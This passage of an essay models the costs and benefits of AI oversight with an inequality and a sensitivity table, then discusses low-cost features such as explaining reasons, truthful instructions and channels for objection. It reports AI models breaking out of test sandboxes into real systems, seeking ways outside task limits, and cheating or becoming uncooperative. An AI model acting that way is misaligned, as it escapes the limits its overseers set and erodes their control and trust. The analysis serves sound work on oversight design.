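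q·d·L > Δ·(1 − d)·L + (1 − q − Δ)·h

The left side is the harm that oversight prevents. The right side is the harm that still gets through from systems that oversight has made uncooperative, and the lost cooperation of the other systems.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 1 percent, d is 80 percent, L is 10,000 and h is 5. The left side is then 80. If Δ is zero, the right side is about 5, and h would have to reach about 81 before oversight stopped being worthwhile. With h at 5, oversight is worthwhile unless it raises the share of uncooperative systems by more than about 3.8 percentage points (Δ), from 1 percent to almost 5.

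| Change to the example | Largest Δ at which oversight still pays, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Lost cooperation costs 50 instead of 5 | 1.6 |
| The loss is 100,000 instead of 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Oversight stops 50 percent of the harm | 0.9 |
| Oversight stops 95 percent of the harm | 18.2 |
| The chance of an uncooperative system is 0.1 percent | 0.15 |

When the loss is very large, h hardly matters and the limit on Δ approaches q·d / (1 − d). A larger possible disaster therefore does not justify oversight regardless of its side effects. If oversight made uncooperative systems six times as common and stopped only 80 percent of the harm, it would do net damage however large L was.

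The dispute about heavy oversight thus depends on Δ, which human studies do not measure for AI. They mostly measure h, the contribution that willing people hold back. An agent in Zurich who gave 15 points instead of 25 held back points but did not try to steal from the principal. The closest human equivalent of Δ is dishonesty that control causes in honest people, and there is little sign of it. Monitoring did not increase theft in Belot and Schröder's coin experiment or in the American restaurants. But the people in these studies had settled habits, whereas a model's dispositions are still forming during much of its oversight.

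Someone who expects Δ to be close to zero should favour heavy oversight for almost any plausible values of the other parameters. Someone who thinks training under suspicion could turn one cooperative system in 20 against its developers should oppose it in the first example, but accept it if d were 95 percent. Δ could be negative, because oversight includes finding and correcting bad behaviour, and Anthropic found evidence that training aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce cheating.

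The inequality leaves out the cost of running the oversight. If that cost were 20 per system, the limit in the first example would fall from 3.8 to 2.8 percentage points. The inequality also compares full oversight with none, but developers usually decide whether to add one more layer. Suppose existing oversight stops 80 percent of the harm and has not changed q, and a new layer raises d to 90 percent and h from 5 to 6. The new layer is worthwhile only if it increases q by less than about 0.9 percentage points. Later layers have less harm left to prevent, so a smaller side effect is enough to make them not worth adding.

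### Features that cost little

Some features that reduced the harm of control among people can be added to AI oversight without making it less strict. Keeping it strict matters because, in the first example, lowering d by one percentage point loses 1 unit per system, while eliminating h entirely would save just under 5. A developer should therefore not weaken oversight by even five points to please a model, unless that also lowers Δ.

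Giving reasons is the easiest feature to adopt. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the constitution thoroughly explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, which resembles the informational rule that Koestner's young painters heard. It also warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution's ideals. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, and Claude models still got into real systems during tests that year, so explanation alone was not enough. The pandemic experiment gives another reason to expect wording to have little effect.

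Developers should at least not tell a model anything false. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction remains valid even if someone misconfigures the test.

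Uniform rules do little harm where developers already set safeguards by capability, but exceptions sometimes make sense. Claude's constitution, for example, covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialized models do not fully fit it.

Unlike feedback to an employee, feedback to a model usually has no effect after the conversation ends. Within a task, a monitor's message can still identify which boundary the model has reached and what it may do instead. A blocked action can also give feedback to the people who set the task, because it may show that the task was broken. Anthropic asks testers to confirm beforehand that a challenge is solvable, since models that cannot finish a task are more likely to look for a way outside its limits. In Adler and Borys's terms, this approach treats a departure from the rules as a possible fault in the procedure, without permitting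 the departure.

The constitution also lets Claude disagree strongly with a form of oversight through legitimate channels, as long as it does not resist by lying or sabotage. People value a say even when it cannot change the decision, so a channel for objections might help without giving the model a veto. An uncooperative model could use the channel to argue for weaker oversight, and someone has to read the objections. But objections could also reveal a badly designed check, which would be useful whether or not the model has feelings. The same applies to Anthropic's recommendation that models in sandbox tests be told to stop and report any way out they find.

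Anthropic has also banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, effective November 2026. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that the company does not claim Claude can suffer and presents the rule as a precaution under uncertainty. The ban exempts testing and research, so it does not weaken oversight.

No one knows whether any of these features lowers h or Δ in a model. A developer could learn more by training copies of a model under the same monitoring, giving only some of them honest reasons for it and a way to object, and then comparing their unchecked work.
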